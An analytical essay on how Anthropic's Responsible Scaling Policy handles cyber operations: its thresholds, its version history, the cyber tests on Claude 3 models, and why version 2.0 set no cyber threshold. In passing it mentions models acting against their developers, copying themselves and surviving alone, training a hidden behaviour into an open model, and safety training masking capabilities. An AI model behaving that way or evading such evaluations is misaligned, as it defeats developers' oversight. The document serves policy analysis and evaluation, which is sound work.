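# Cyber Operations in Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy

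## What is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and how do its thresholds work?

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) ties the precautions that Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude AI models, takes with a model to what that model can do. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. Version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024, set formal thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and for the automation of AI research itself. It set no threshold for cyber operations, meaning attacks on computer systems, but listed them separately among capabilities to investigate, with no required safeguards.

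### A voluntary policy

Anthropic's central commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, is not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures keep the risk at an acceptable level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems as examples of catastrophic harm. Fraud, misinformation and incitement to violence fall under a separate Usage Policy, which governs what customers may do with the models. Anthropic hoped that other developers would adopt similar frameworks and that regulators might learn from them. It credited the general approach to METR, a non-profit AI safety organisation.

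The RSP is voluntary, as Anthropic (2026) said when it announced version 3.0. The company writes the rules, decides whether it has kept them, and can change them. Under version 2.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board of directors approved them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body whose role in this process was advisory. Version 3.4 has the same arrangement. Anthropic must publish each new version, with a log of changes, on or before the day it takes effect.

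The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took over the role in October 2024. Where the policy's text was ambiguous, he or the chief executive decided how to interpret it.

Under version 2.0, Anthropic might also lower its own safeguards if a rival developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without comparable safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to the danger. If it did lower them, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

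The policy included some checks on compliance. Staff could report breaches anonymously, and about once a year an outside reviewer was to examine whether Anthropic had followed its main procedures, though not whether its conclusions were right. Anthropic's first review of its own compliance found small lapses. For instance, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out standard prompting techniques that can raise a model's score. By Anthropic's own assessment, these lapses posed minimal risk.

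### Safety levels

An AI Safety Level (ASL) Standard is a set of technical and operational measures for training and deploying models safely. The levels are modeled on biosafety levels, the graded containment rules for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) gives a chess-playing program as an example of ASL-1, the lowest level. In October 2024, all of Anthropic's models were under ASL-2. Version 2.0 of the policy uses the term ASL only for safeguards, whereas version 1.0 also allowed it to describe models, as in "ASL-3 model".

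Each Standard has two parts. The Deployment Standard covers how people use the model, including Anthropic's own staff. The Security Standard covers theft, especially of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on other machines without Anthropic's controls.

ASL-2 was a baseline for deployment and security. Its deployment measures included training models to refuse harmful requests, detecting misuse automatically and paying people who report universal jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards across the board). It also required security likely to stop most opportunistic attackers.

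ASL-3 required much more. For deployment, Anthropic had to show that its defences would hold against persistent attempts at misuse. This included showing through red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, that people with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to get consistent help that greatly raised their ability to cause a catastrophe, compared with other available tools. For security, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights well against criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies, its own employees and broad, untargeted state hacking programmes. The company expected this security work to occupy roughly 5 to 10% of its workforce. ASL-3 did not require protection against state programmes that single out Anthropic, or against about ten non-state groups able to build new attacks from undiscovered software flaws.

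### The two thresholds of version 2.0

A Capability Threshold is a preset level of ability at which existing safeguards no longer suffice. The Required Safeguards are those Anthropic must have in place once a model reaches that level, and they may be a whole ASL Standard or only one half of it.

The threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. A model that reached this threshold needed to meet both the ASL-3 deployment standard and the ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic reasoned that many more people could then cause this kind of damage, and that there was no clear reason to expect defences to improve at the same pace.

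Anthropic tried to define the vague word "significantly" by comparing what an attacker could achieve with full access to the model to what the same attacker could achieve with the online resources of 2023. The comparison assumed an attacker with funding, up to a year and no specialist knowledge at the start. Anthropic kept a confidential list of worrying capabilities to work from, but it admitted that the comparison is hard to make in practice and that it was unsure how to choose a specific cut-off, so a formal threshold in version 2.0 was not necessarily precise.

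A model reaches the threshold for autonomous AI research and development if it can do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely, or if it can bring about a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic expressed this acceleration in terms of effective compute, which combines the raw computation used to train a model with improvements in the algorithms. If a new model performs as well as the old one would have with four times the training computation, effective compute has risen fourfold.

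Anthropic estimated that the normal pace of AI progress between 2018 and 2024 was about 35-fold a year. This figure was the product of three estimates: 4.2-fold growth in computation, 2.8-fold growth in algorithmic efficiency, and a 3-fold gain from improvements made after training, which was an informal guess. "Dramatic acceleration" meant two years of progress at that pace in one year, which is 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold. Anthropic rounded this to about 1,000-fold.

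The safeguards for this threshold were less settled. Anthropic required at least the ASL-3 Security Standard and expected to need stronger security that could prevent theft by state-level attackers. It also expected to require a strong argument about the risk of models pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic could leave the details for later because it had set an earlier checkpoint, the ability to complete, without help, a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. Anthropic could treat any model that fell short of this checkpoint as below the full threshold. Once a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would do more testing and specify the safeguards more exactly. It aimed to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by that point.

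Anthropic later changed both thresholds in version 2.1. It added a second CBRN threshold, for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and split the two halves of the AI research threshold into separate levels. It has since reworded the research threshold again, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which the company says it has met the current threshold.

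### From a new model to a decision

Under version 2.0, Anthropic first ran a preliminary assessment to decide whether a model needed full testing. A model needed it if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to go through the full process, meaning that it met either of two conditions. The first was a fourfold or greater rise in effective compute, judged by automated tests in fields relevant to the risks. The second was six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements in elicitation, which means getting better performance out of a model through methods such as better prompts or software that lets it work through many steps. Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no measure of their effect. Version 1.0 had set the interval at three months, which Anthropic found pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing well.

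A model below both marks needed no further testing. This rule could miss a sudden jump in one narrow skill, because Anthropic planned to track effective compute on a weighted mix of material such as coding and science, and such a jump might barely move the average. The Responsible Scaling Officer could order a full assessment anyway, which is presumably the remedy, but this relies on somebody noticing the jump.

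The comprehensive assessment put a harder question: was the model unlikely to reach any threshold, barring surprising advances in widely available ways of improving it? Anthropic had to do four things to answer yes:

- map the most likely and most consequential ways in which someone could cause harm with the model, and show that it had not overlooked a substantial one;
- run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and check that a poor score reflected the model and not a badly built test;
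- try as hard as a realistic attacker would to get dangerous help out of the model;
- forecast, informally, how much results might improve before the next full round.

Because Anthropic assumed that attackers might break a model's safeguards or steal its weights, it tested versions without the usual safety training. That training can make a model refuse a question about nerve agents that it could otherwise answer, which would hide the capability from testers.

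Anthropic aimed to finish the whole assessment, including the deployment decision, within about a month. Staff wrote up the findings in a Capability Report, where they had to make an affirmative case that the model was far enough below each threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether to accept that case and whether to deploy the model. Before deploying, they had to share the decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they didn't need approval from either. Anthropic published a summary when it released the model.

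If Anthropic could not show that a model was below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it, so doubt favoured stronger safeguards, at least on paper. Anthropic foresaw that there might be a substantial period when it could neither demonstrate that a model was close to a threshold nor rule out the danger. Something like this happened with AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the research thresholds, but acknowledged that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and required more subjective assessments than it liked.

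Once the default applied, Anthropic had to implement the ASL-3 safeguards, document them in a Safeguards Report for the same two officers, and run a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need ASL-4, whose thresholds it had not yet written. It also promised to notify the US government of any model that needed more than ASL-2. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use interim measures, such as blocking certain answers or switching to a weaker model for certain subjects. Failing that, it would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until ASL-3 security was in place. Anthropic thought withdrawal and deletion would rarely be necessary.

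The policy's weak point was that it relied heavily on the judgement of two executives. Under version 1.0, the board had approved specific evaluations in advance. Anthropic dropped this practice in version 2.0, saying that its best tests changed too often and that fixed tests could miss new risks or raise alarms too early. These are fair reasons, but the change made it harder for outsiders to check a published score against a published threshold.

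Still, the policy set some kind of threshold for both CBRN weapons and AI research, and Anthropic had to show that its models were below it. The policy set no threshold for cyber operations, so no hacking result, however strong, could trigger the default by itself.

### Terms from computer security

Anthropic used several technical terms for cyber attacks in version 2.0 without defining them, and others recur in its test results.

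A *zero-day* is a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it, who have therefore had zero days to do so. Since no fix exists, even a carefully maintained system is open to attack. An *exploit* is the code or technique that takes advantage of a flaw, and an *exploit chain* combines several flaws into one attack. Attackers use chains because modern software has layers of defence. One flaw might let a malicious web page run code inside a browser, a second might let that code escape the sandbox that isolates the browser from the rest of the machine, and a third might give the attacker control of the whole machine. Building a new chain from zero-days is much harder than reusing a published flaw, because the attacker has to discover each flaw and then make the exploits work together.

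*Malware* is software written to do harm, for example by stealing data, locking files for ransom or disabling equipment. A *network intrusion* is unauthorised entry into an organisation's computers. The intruder usually starts from one weakly defended machine, moves on to others, and may try to stay unnoticed for months.

The remaining two terms describe tests. In a *capture-the-flag challenge* (CTF), the solver must exploit a planted flaw to find a hidden string, the "flag". Scoring is simple because the solver either produces the string or does not. However, most challenges isolate a single skill, and the solver knows there is something to find. A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network on which testers can safely try multi-step attacks. This is closer to a real intrusion, though it may still be easier if the range has no active defenders.

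### Versions of the policy

Anthropic lists nine versions. As of 13 November 2026, version 3.4 was the latest.

| Version | Effective date |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 |

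## How did the first version of the policy, in 2023, treat cyber threats?

Version 1.0 had no separate entry for cyber operations. Anthropic treated cyber attacks as one form of catastrophic misuse, and any model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse needed ASL-3 safeguards. In principle, a model's ability to help with cyber attacks could therefore trigger stronger safeguards until October 2024.

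### Cyber attacks as a kind of misuse

In version 1.0, Anthropic identified two general sources of catastrophic risk. One was autonomy, the possibility that a model might spread and act against its developers' intentions. The other was misuse, and Anthropic's example was a model that helps people create "CBRN or cyber threats".

The rule came a few pages later and did not mention any specific field. A model belonged at ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of deliberate, catastrophic harm by spreading capabilities to more people, making attacks cheaper or enabling new ones. The rule covered cyber threats because Anthropic had already counted them as misuse.

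In the 2023 policy, a catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. A ransomware attack on one company would normally fall far short of that. Anthropic measured the added risk against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks, and it expected models to help non-state attackers first. It left states, and about ten groups with state-level resources, to higher safety levels. This was a large exclusion for cyber attacks, because states run many of the most capable hacking operations.

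The rule was strict in other respects. Anthropic judged a model by what it could do after further improvements that cost less than 1% as much as its training, so a model that refused to write an exploit could still qualify. Anthropic thought anyone who stole the model could almost certainly train the refusals away within that budget. The baseline also excluded other companies' models, so even if a rival had already released a model that could help with catastrophic cyber attacks, Anthropic could not cite this as a reason to treat its own as safe.

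Under the 2023 policy, a model that started at ASL-3 might later drop to ASL-2 if, for example, biological or cyber defences improved. Anthropic would apply the safeguards first and could relax them once those defences existed. In version 2.0, the possible defensive use of cyber skills became one of the reasons for not setting a cyber threshold.

### What a cyber-capable model would have needed

If a test showed warning signs of ASL-3 ability, Anthropic had to have the ASL-3 security measures in place before training the model further. If they were not ready, it had to pause training and analyse the risk. If a model had already passed the threshold for ASL-3 ability, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them.

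Deployment required a separate round of red-teaming. World-class experts would attack the model with its safeguards switched on, and Anthropic could deploy it only if they failed to get help that would significantly enable catastrophic misuse. Anthropic expected this to take at least many dozens of hours per topic, and the topics had to include extreme CBRN risks and cybersecurity.

This requirement applied to every ASL-3 model, whatever capability had put it at that level. A model that reached ASL-3 only because of its knowledge of biology would still have had to withstand expert attempts to use it for cyber attacks.

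Cyber attacks also appeared in Anthropic's early guess at ASL-4. One possible criterion was that AI models had become the main source of national security risk in a major area, such as cyber attacks or biological weapons. Anthropic gave the example of security professionals mostly meaning attacks carried out with AI when they talked about cybersecurity. This would have been an odd thing to test for, since it describes the state of the world more than the abilities of a particular model. Anthropic warned that its guesses about higher levels would probably bear little resemblance to the final version.

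### Hacking tasks in the autonomy tests

Hacking ability could also bring a model to ASL-3 through a test of whether the model could gather resources and survive on its own if nobody tried to stop it. Anthropic listed five placeholder tasks that it would use if it had to run the test immediately. Several were hacking tasks that involved stealing credentials, spreading between weakly protected machines or exploiting a flaw in a web service.

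Each task was meant to take a competent human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it met the ASL-3 threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks, or three of the five. A model could in principle have met it by passing only the hacking tasks. The skills involved were elementary compared with those needed for a catastrophic attack, and Anthropic set the threshold low to leave a margin of safety.

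This second route relied on tasks that Anthropic expected to replace, so it is not evidence of a considered position on cyber risk. But it did include some basic hacking skills in a published test with a published pass mark. The text of the policy set out no such test for the misuse clause.

### The plan for cyber evaluations

Anthropic set out a method for designing misuse tests, which it would apply to each field of concern in turn, including cyber. It would start with threat models describing who might attack, their aims, methods and targets, and how likely and how damaging the attack would be. It would then work out which improvements in capability would make the risk unacceptable. Finally, it would design evaluations by looking for measurable signs that a model had those capabilities or would gain them with further scaling.

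For cyber, this might have meant starting with a criminal group that wants to disable a power grid, asking which part of the job is too hard for the group, and then testing whether a model can do that part. A test designed without the first two steps can show that a model is good at hacking, but not whether its help would make a catastrophe more likely.

When the policy took effect in September 2023, Anthropic had promised to respond to a dangerous level of cyber capability but had not defined one. It had started with biology, where it was already developing evaluations with outside experts and planned a written report and a series of workshops to settle the threat models. For cyber, it said only that it expected to work with experts in the near future, before models posed substantial cyber risks. It also warned of fundamental disagreement at every stage, including over which threat models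 were right and how large an increase in risk would matter.

### The tests on Claude 3 Opus

Cyber tests followed within months. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in May 2024, listed cybersecurity, CBRN and model autonomy as the three fields the company tested before deployment. It ran these tests on frontier models with four times the compute of the last model tested.

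The most detailed public account of a cyber test under version 1.0 is in Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card*, which covers a family of three models released in March 2024. Anthropic tested the largest, Claude 3 Opus, in a version that refused fewer requests than the public one. The cyber tests included capture-the-flag challenges and covered two skills:

- *Vulnerability discovery*: Anthropic gave the model a body of code with an advanced flaw in it, sometimes deliberately obscured, and asked it to locate and describe the flaw.
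- *Exploit development*: the model had to go further and write a working exploit for a flaw of this kind.

Anthropic divided the tests into six classes and set an ASL-3 threshold. To meet it, a model had to succeed at least once in five tries in at least two of the classes. Expert security researchers also had to read the successful transcripts and judge that they showed the intuition of a professional security researcher.

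The numerical part was fairly easy to meet. If the tries are independent, a model that succeeds only one time in ten will clear a given class about 41% of the time. Much therefore depended on the experts, who could decide that a passing score did not reflect real skill. This was a reasonable precaution against badly built tests, but it meant that a passing score alone was not enough to put a model over the threshold.

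Opus did not cross the threshold. Its best reported result was 30% on one of the vulnerability discovery tasks. This was above the one-in-five rate, but the threshold required success in two classes. The experts did not find the transcripts concerning. Anthropic had given the model substantial hints, and the test was set up as if the attacker had already reached the difficult last step of characterising the flaw.

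Without hints, Opus made no meaningful progress on any of the cyber tests. It tended to try generic exploits and often misread code that was designed to mislead an inexperienced researcher. With detailed hints about the structure of an exploit, it could often write a script that needed only a few corrections to work.

I am more cautious about the second finding than the first, because Anthropic thought better prompting and fine-tuning might fix some of the failures. In May, Anthropic disclosed that an internal team assigned to challenge its safety work had also commented on the possibility that the Opus tests did not bring out the model's full abilities. Still, a model that makes no progress without hints is far from being able to help a novice cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

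The autonomy tests had similar results. Anthropic used tasks based on the five placeholders, sometimes in easier forms. Opus failed at least three of them, but it passed a simplified version of one hacking task.

Anthropic classified all the Claude 3 models as ASL-2, but it still ran automated detection of prompts related to cyber and CBRN risks on every one it deployed. This provided some protection against cyber misuse even though no model had reached ASL-3.

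### The tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic published much less about its next major model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, from June 2024, reports that the model outperformed Opus but had not reached four times Opus's effective compute. The policy therefore did not require the full set of tests, but Anthropic ran a range of safety tests anyway.

Anthropic again tested cyber capabilities with capture-the-flag challenges in vulnerability discovery and exploit development. It also set numerical "thresholds of concern" in each field, meant to give early warning that a model was approaching ASL-3. If the model exceeded one, Anthropic planned to convene the Responsible Scaling Officer, the leaders of its evaluation work and outside experts, who would have decided whether the model needed more intensive tests or stronger protections.

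Claude 3.5 Sonnet exceeded none of the thresholds. Anthropic reported that the model was more capable than Opus in risk-relevant areas, but did not give the cyber scores or the cyber threshold. Readers therefore could not tell how far below the threshold the model had scored, or whether the threshold had changed since the tests on Opus.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already gone through safety training when Anthropic tested it, so Anthropic used internal techniques to get answers that the model would otherwise have refused to give. The company acknowledged that the results might still understate the model's abilities, because safety training can make a model hedge its answers even when it does not refuse. The UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body, tested a near-final version before release and shared its results with its American counterpart. Anthropic did not include those results in the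 addendum.

### What version 2.0 changed

In May 2024, while still testing for cyber risks under the old policy, Anthropic announced that it would identify and publish "Red Line Capabilities". These were abilities that would make a model too dangerous to store or deploy under ASL-2 safeguards. The idea became the Capability Thresholds of version 2.0 five months later.

Of the three fields Anthropic had been testing, only CBRN ended up with its own threshold. For autonomy, Anthropic downgraded the old threshold to a software engineering checkpoint and added a new threshold for AI research. It put cyber operations on the list of capabilities to investigate.

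This removed the general misuse clause and the hacking tasks, the two routes by which hacking ability could have brought a model to ASL-3.

Version 2.0 removed the explicit minimum that version 1.0 had set for ASL-3 red-teaming, so the standard no longer lists cybersecurity, or any other field, as a subject that testers must cover. Anthropic instead required its defences to be robust against attempts to misuse "the capability in question", which presumably means the one that triggered the standard. On that reading, a model that reached ASL-3 because of CBRN weapons would need strong defences against CBRN misuse, but Anthropic would not have to show that the model could withstand a determined effort to use it for hacking. A broader interpretation is possible, because the red-teaming criterion refers to catastrophic harm in general.

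Anthropic listed eleven changes in the changelog for version 2.0 but did not mention any of this. For autonomy, it explained that it had originally adopted the trigger to have some threshold while it learned more, and that it no longer thought abilities at that level would require ASL-3. It gave no such explanation for cyber.

The changelog's omission of the cyber change is only weak evidence that Anthropic left it out deliberately. Anthropic said the changelog described the most notable changes, and it may not have considered this one of them. The new cyber entry was also in the main text, where anyone could read it. But Anthropic had promised in version 1.0 to note any updates in the document, and a reader who relied on the changelog would not have learned that cyber misuse had ever been a trigger.

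A similar question later arose over another 2023 promise, to define ASL-4 by the time Anthropic reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in Obsolete, an online publication about AI, reported that the main version history did not explicitly mention the removal of that promise, although a marked-up comparison linked from the same page did discuss it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated.

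### Did Anthropic remove a binding trigger?

Version 2.0 may have removed a commitment that could have required Anthropic to act on a strong result in cyber testing. Or the old clause may have been too vague to require anything, in which case version 2.0 only made Anthropic's actual position explicit.

The text of version 1.0 supports the view that Anthropic removed something. Its language was mandatory, it named cyber threats, and it set definite consequences for crossing the line. It is also hard to argue that the clause was too vague to trigger anything, because Anthropic had turned it into a cyber threshold with a pass mark of two classes in six. When Anthropic classified Claude 3 as ASL-2, it cited the absence of warning signs in its tests, including the cyber tests.

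The threshold in the model card was less firm than its numbers made it seem. Anthropic had not published a cyber threat model, so it is unclear why a model with the skills of a professional security researcher would substantially raise the risk of catastrophe. There are already many such researchers, and most of them could not cause damage on that scale. The threshold also depended partly on experts' judgment. Even if a model had crossed it, Anthropic could have concluded that the test was overly conservative and written a new one, provided it updated the policy before resuming training.

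In May 2024, Anthropic conceded that the original policy was ambiguous in places and that specifying test results in advance could produce "somewhat crude or arbitrary thresholds". These comments lend some support to the criticism that the policy was vague, though neither was about cyber in particular.

Vagueness cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the same clause covered CBRN weapons. Anthropic was also unsure where to draw the line for those, and in version 2.0 it adopted a threshold that still depended on the word "significantly". It could have done the same for cyber operations, so the reason for treating them differently must have been specific to them or to how well Anthropic understood them.

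"Removed" seems to me the more accurate word, though the threshold Anthropic removed was rough and no model had come close to crossing it. The practical loss in October 2024 was probably small, given how badly Opus had done without hints, but it would matter more with a later and better model. If a model crossed the cyber threshold under version 1.0, Anthropic would have had to either apply ASL-3 safeguards or publicly change the policy and defend its reasons, whereas under version 2.0 it would have to keep assessing the risk and document what it found.

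## What does the 2024 entry on cyber operations say, and why does it set no threshold?

Version 2.0 of the policy has two tables of capabilities. The first pairs each Capability Threshold with its Required Safeguards. The second has a single row, for Cyber Operations, and instead of safeguards it has only a column for "ongoing assessment". Anthropic defined this capability as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Its examples were discovering new zero-day exploit chains, developing complex malware, and orchestrating extensive network intrusions that are hard to detect.

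Anthropic believed that cyber abilities could pose serious risks and might require stronger safeguards than ASL-2. It set no threshold because it did not yet know where to put one or which safeguards it should trigger. It also thought the same abilities might help defenders enough to make stronger safeguards unnecessary.

### What the definition covers

A model enhances an attack if it makes a human attacker faster or more successful, and automates one if it carries out the attack itself. Either is enough to qualify, so the entry would cover a model that attacked no better than a skilled human team if it could replace the team, since its user could run many copies at once.

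The cyber entry does not make clear how much enhancement counts as significant. For CBRN weapons, Anthropic at least specified a baseline and a type of attacker. The cyber entry has neither, and the appendix that spells out the other thresholds does not cover cyber operations. If a model saves an expert a week's work on an exploit, nobody could tell from the text whether that is significant.

The entry doesn't specify which attackers it is concerned with, and this is probably the more serious gap. An unskilled criminal needs help with almost every step, while a state hacking unit already has the ordinary skills and would gain mostly from new zero-days, so the same model could help one a lot and the other very little. All three examples describe professional work, which is consistent with either the worry that a model might make strong attackers stronger or the quite different worry that it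 might let amateurs carry out professional attacks.

The words "sophisticated" and "destructive" narrow the definition further. The first presumably excludes mass phishing emails and the reuse of published exploits, and the second plain theft. Anthropic gave no figure for the damage. Since the policy as a whole deals with catastrophic risks, it is reasonable to assume the entry means attacks on that scale, but this is an inference.

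### Three borderline cases

Ransomware run by unskilled criminals is destructive in the ordinary sense, because victims lose access to their files and may have to shut down. If a model wrote complex malware that the criminals could not have written themselves, the entry would cover it, since "sophisticated" describes the attack, not the attackers. If the model only helped them adapt a simple, well-known program and send it to thousands of firms, the attack would be crude and would probably fall outside the definition, even if it did more damage in total.

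Later work at Anthropic casts doubt on this exclusion. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) maps real AI-assisted attacks onto MITRE ATT&CK, a database of the tactics and techniques that attackers use. The patterns it found challenge the assumption that technical sophistication, or the range of an attacker's techniques, is a good measure of risk. The paper is about attackers rather than models, and it was published about twenty months after the entry took effect. Still, if sophistication is a poor guide to danger, a definition limited to sophisticated attacks may miss part of the risk.

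The entry seems to exclude quiet espionage, which destroys nothing, but Anthropic's third example, the extensive intrusion that is hard to detect, describes how spies work. The two are mostly consistent if the definition is about what a model can do, regardless of how an attacker uses it. An intruder who has spent months unnoticed in a power company's network might copy documents or try to shut down equipment, and getting in and staying hidden take much the same skills either way. On this reading, a model that could run such an intrusion meets the definition even if people have only used it for spying.

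The third case is a model that finds flaws but cannot exploit them. Anthropic's first example is discovering exploit chains, not single flaws, so such a model seems to fall short of it. However, a skilled attacker could write exploits for a list of unknown flaws without the model's help, so providing the list would arguably be a significant enhancement. Defenders would also most like to have this model, because they can often fix a flaw without building an exploit for it. Anthropic had tested finding and exploiting flaws separately on Claude 3 Opus, but it did not separate the two skills in the entry.

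The loose wording did little harm on a watch list, because no safeguards depended on it. Anthropic would have needed to settle all three cases before turning the definition into a threshold, which gives some support to its first reason for not setting one.

### Anthropic's reasons for waiting

Anthropic gave reasons for the watch list as a whole, but cyber operations were the only item on it, so these are in effect its reasons for treating cyber as it did. The first was that the exact threshold was unclear. A cyber threshold has to mark the point at which a model's hacking skill could really contribute to catastrophe, and a model could be a good hacker long before that.

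The second reason was that the right safeguards were unclear. Anthropic did not elaborate, but both halves of ASL-3 present difficulties. The owner of a program and someone planning to attack it may ask the same question about its flaws, so a filter that blocks the question stops both. Anthropic was still building its ASL-3 deployment safeguards in October 2024, and in its published plans for them, it singled out CBRN misuse.

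The ASL-3 security standard did not require protection against the most capable attackers. Anthropic justified this by saying it expected tests to confirm that an ASL-3 model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That expectation is doubtful for a model that discovers zero-day exploit chains, because the most capable attackers are the best placed to use those exploits. Such a model might have needed stronger security than ASL-3, but Anthropic had not yet defined a higher standard.

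The third reason was about defence. Anthropic said only that, by the time models had these capabilities, there might be evidence that a higher standard was unnecessary, for example because of their defensive use.

For these reasons, Anthropic concluded that it should keep assessing the risks and aim to set thresholds and safeguards in a later version. This conclusion depends on an unstated assumption that Anthropic would have time to set a threshold before a model passed it. Anthropic gave no deadline for setting one. In its summaries of the next two versions, 2.1 and 2.2, it mentioned no change on cyber operations.

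Anthropic promised in version 2.0 to consider additional risks once a model reached the software engineering checkpoint, and in version 2.1 to re-evaluate its thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. Neither commitment depended on a model's cyber ability, so a model could in principle become much better at hacking without prompting a review.

### Defence against cyber attacks and against CBRN weapons

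Anthropic justified the ASL-3 requirement for CBRN weapons partly by saying that there was "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". It reversed this burden of proof for cyber operations, where it treated the mere possibility of better defences as a reason to wait. Anthropic could have applied the same test to cyber, but the policy does not address whether there was a clear reason to expect defences to keep up.

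There is a decent case for treating the two fields differently. Software owners can use the same skills as attackers to find flaws, and they can look first, before releasing the software. Once a fix exists, copying it to other machines costs almost nothing. A new pathogen is much harder to counter, since a vaccine may take months or years to develop, test and distribute.

The argument that these capabilities also help defenders is strongest for finding flaws, the first of Anthropic's examples. Complex malware has fewer defensive uses, though defenders might want new samples to test their detection tools. Among defenders, the ability to run a hidden intrusion mainly helps companies that pay testers to break into their networks. Even a known flaw remains dangerous until people install the fix, and hospitals and utilities often run old software that they cannot easily update. A model that helps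 both sides could therefore give attackers the advantage for a while.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in *Tipping the Scales* (2025) that decisions about AI research, development and deployment can shape the balance between cyber attack and defence. It recommended investing in AI research that favours defence and improving the evaluation of cyber capabilities. If this is right, Anthropic could not simply wait to see whether attackers or defenders gained more, because its own decisions about who got a capable model, and when, would affect the outcome. A model's defensive value would then be more a reason to design safeguards that favour defenders than a reason to do without safeguards.

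The ASL-3 Deployment Standard already allowed something like this. Anthropic could give trusted users a version of a model with fewer safeguards if it vetted them and had other controls, such as monitoring. Version 1.0 had described a similar arrangement for biology, in which vetted cancer researchers might get access to capabilities that could be harmful in other hands. So Anthropic had already faced the dual-use problem in biology, and had dealt with it by controlling access while keeping the threshold.

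Anthropic could reply that it could hardly vet the huge number of programmers who need to find and fix software flaws, whereas the few people with a legitimate need for dangerous biology mostly work at known institutions. This is a good argument against applying the deployment half of ASL-3 to every question about cybersecurity. It does not apply to the security half, because defenders lose nothing when Anthropic protects a model's weights from theft.

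### Uncertainty about the other thresholds

Anthropic was also uncertain about the capabilities for which it did set thresholds, as its admission about the CBRN cut-off shows. In May 2024, it had reported that experts reasonably disagreed, even about CBRN, over which risks to prioritise and how new capabilities might cause harm. For AI research, it set a threshold but left most of the safeguards for later. Anthropic had therefore made commitments even when the threshold or the safeguards were unclear.

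The best reply is that cyber had both problems, and in a worse form. For CBRN weapons, Anthropic had a confidential list of worrying capabilities, which it planned to share with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It mentioned no such list for cyber. A cyber threshold with so little basis might have forced expensive measures at an arbitrary point, or falsely reassured people.

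This explains why Anthropic could not write a good cyber threshold in 2024, but not why a rough one would have been worse than none. In its May 2024 post, the company had said that clear commitments make it harder for production pressures to loosen standards, which is a reason to set limits in advance even if they are crude. That pressure is, if anything, stronger for cyber, because finding flaws in code is so close to the programming ability that customers pay for. Anthropic also warned in the post that overly specific requirements are unlikely to last where research questions remain open. In October, it gave more weight to the case for clear commitments for CBRN weapons, and to the warning about specific requirements for cyber.

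A company can also set a cautious limit without knowing exactly where the danger begins. A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team explained how in a reply to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong forum post that criticized version 2.0. Staff used "red line" for the dangerous capability itself and "yellow line" for a lower test score, past which they could no longer rule that capability out. Crossing the yellow line should trigger the safeguards. People can agree on a low yellow line even if they disagree about the red line.

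Anthropic had already drawn a line of this sort for cyber when it tested Claude 3 Opus. The AI policy think tank IAPS objected to such lines in *Responsible Scaling*. It found the replication boundary for the same model hard to translate into a level of risk to society, and argued that companies should define their risk thresholds as an absolute risk above a baseline, such as a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe caused by AI. A cyber pass mark would not have met this standard, but neither did the CBRN threshold that Anthropic adopted.

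### The withdrawn threshold for autonomous replication

Anthropic had tried a provisional threshold before, in version 1.0's test of whether a model could copy itself and survive on its own. Its five placeholder tasks included hacking tasks, training a hidden behaviour into an openly available model, and adding a feature to a web programming tool. Anthropic allowed about $1,000 of computation for each attempt, roughly the cost of eight hours of an expert's time.

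Anthropic aimed for a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. It said that a model at ASL-3 would be unlikely to survive in the real world or to get past simple security measures. It worried more that someone might steal the model and misuse it.

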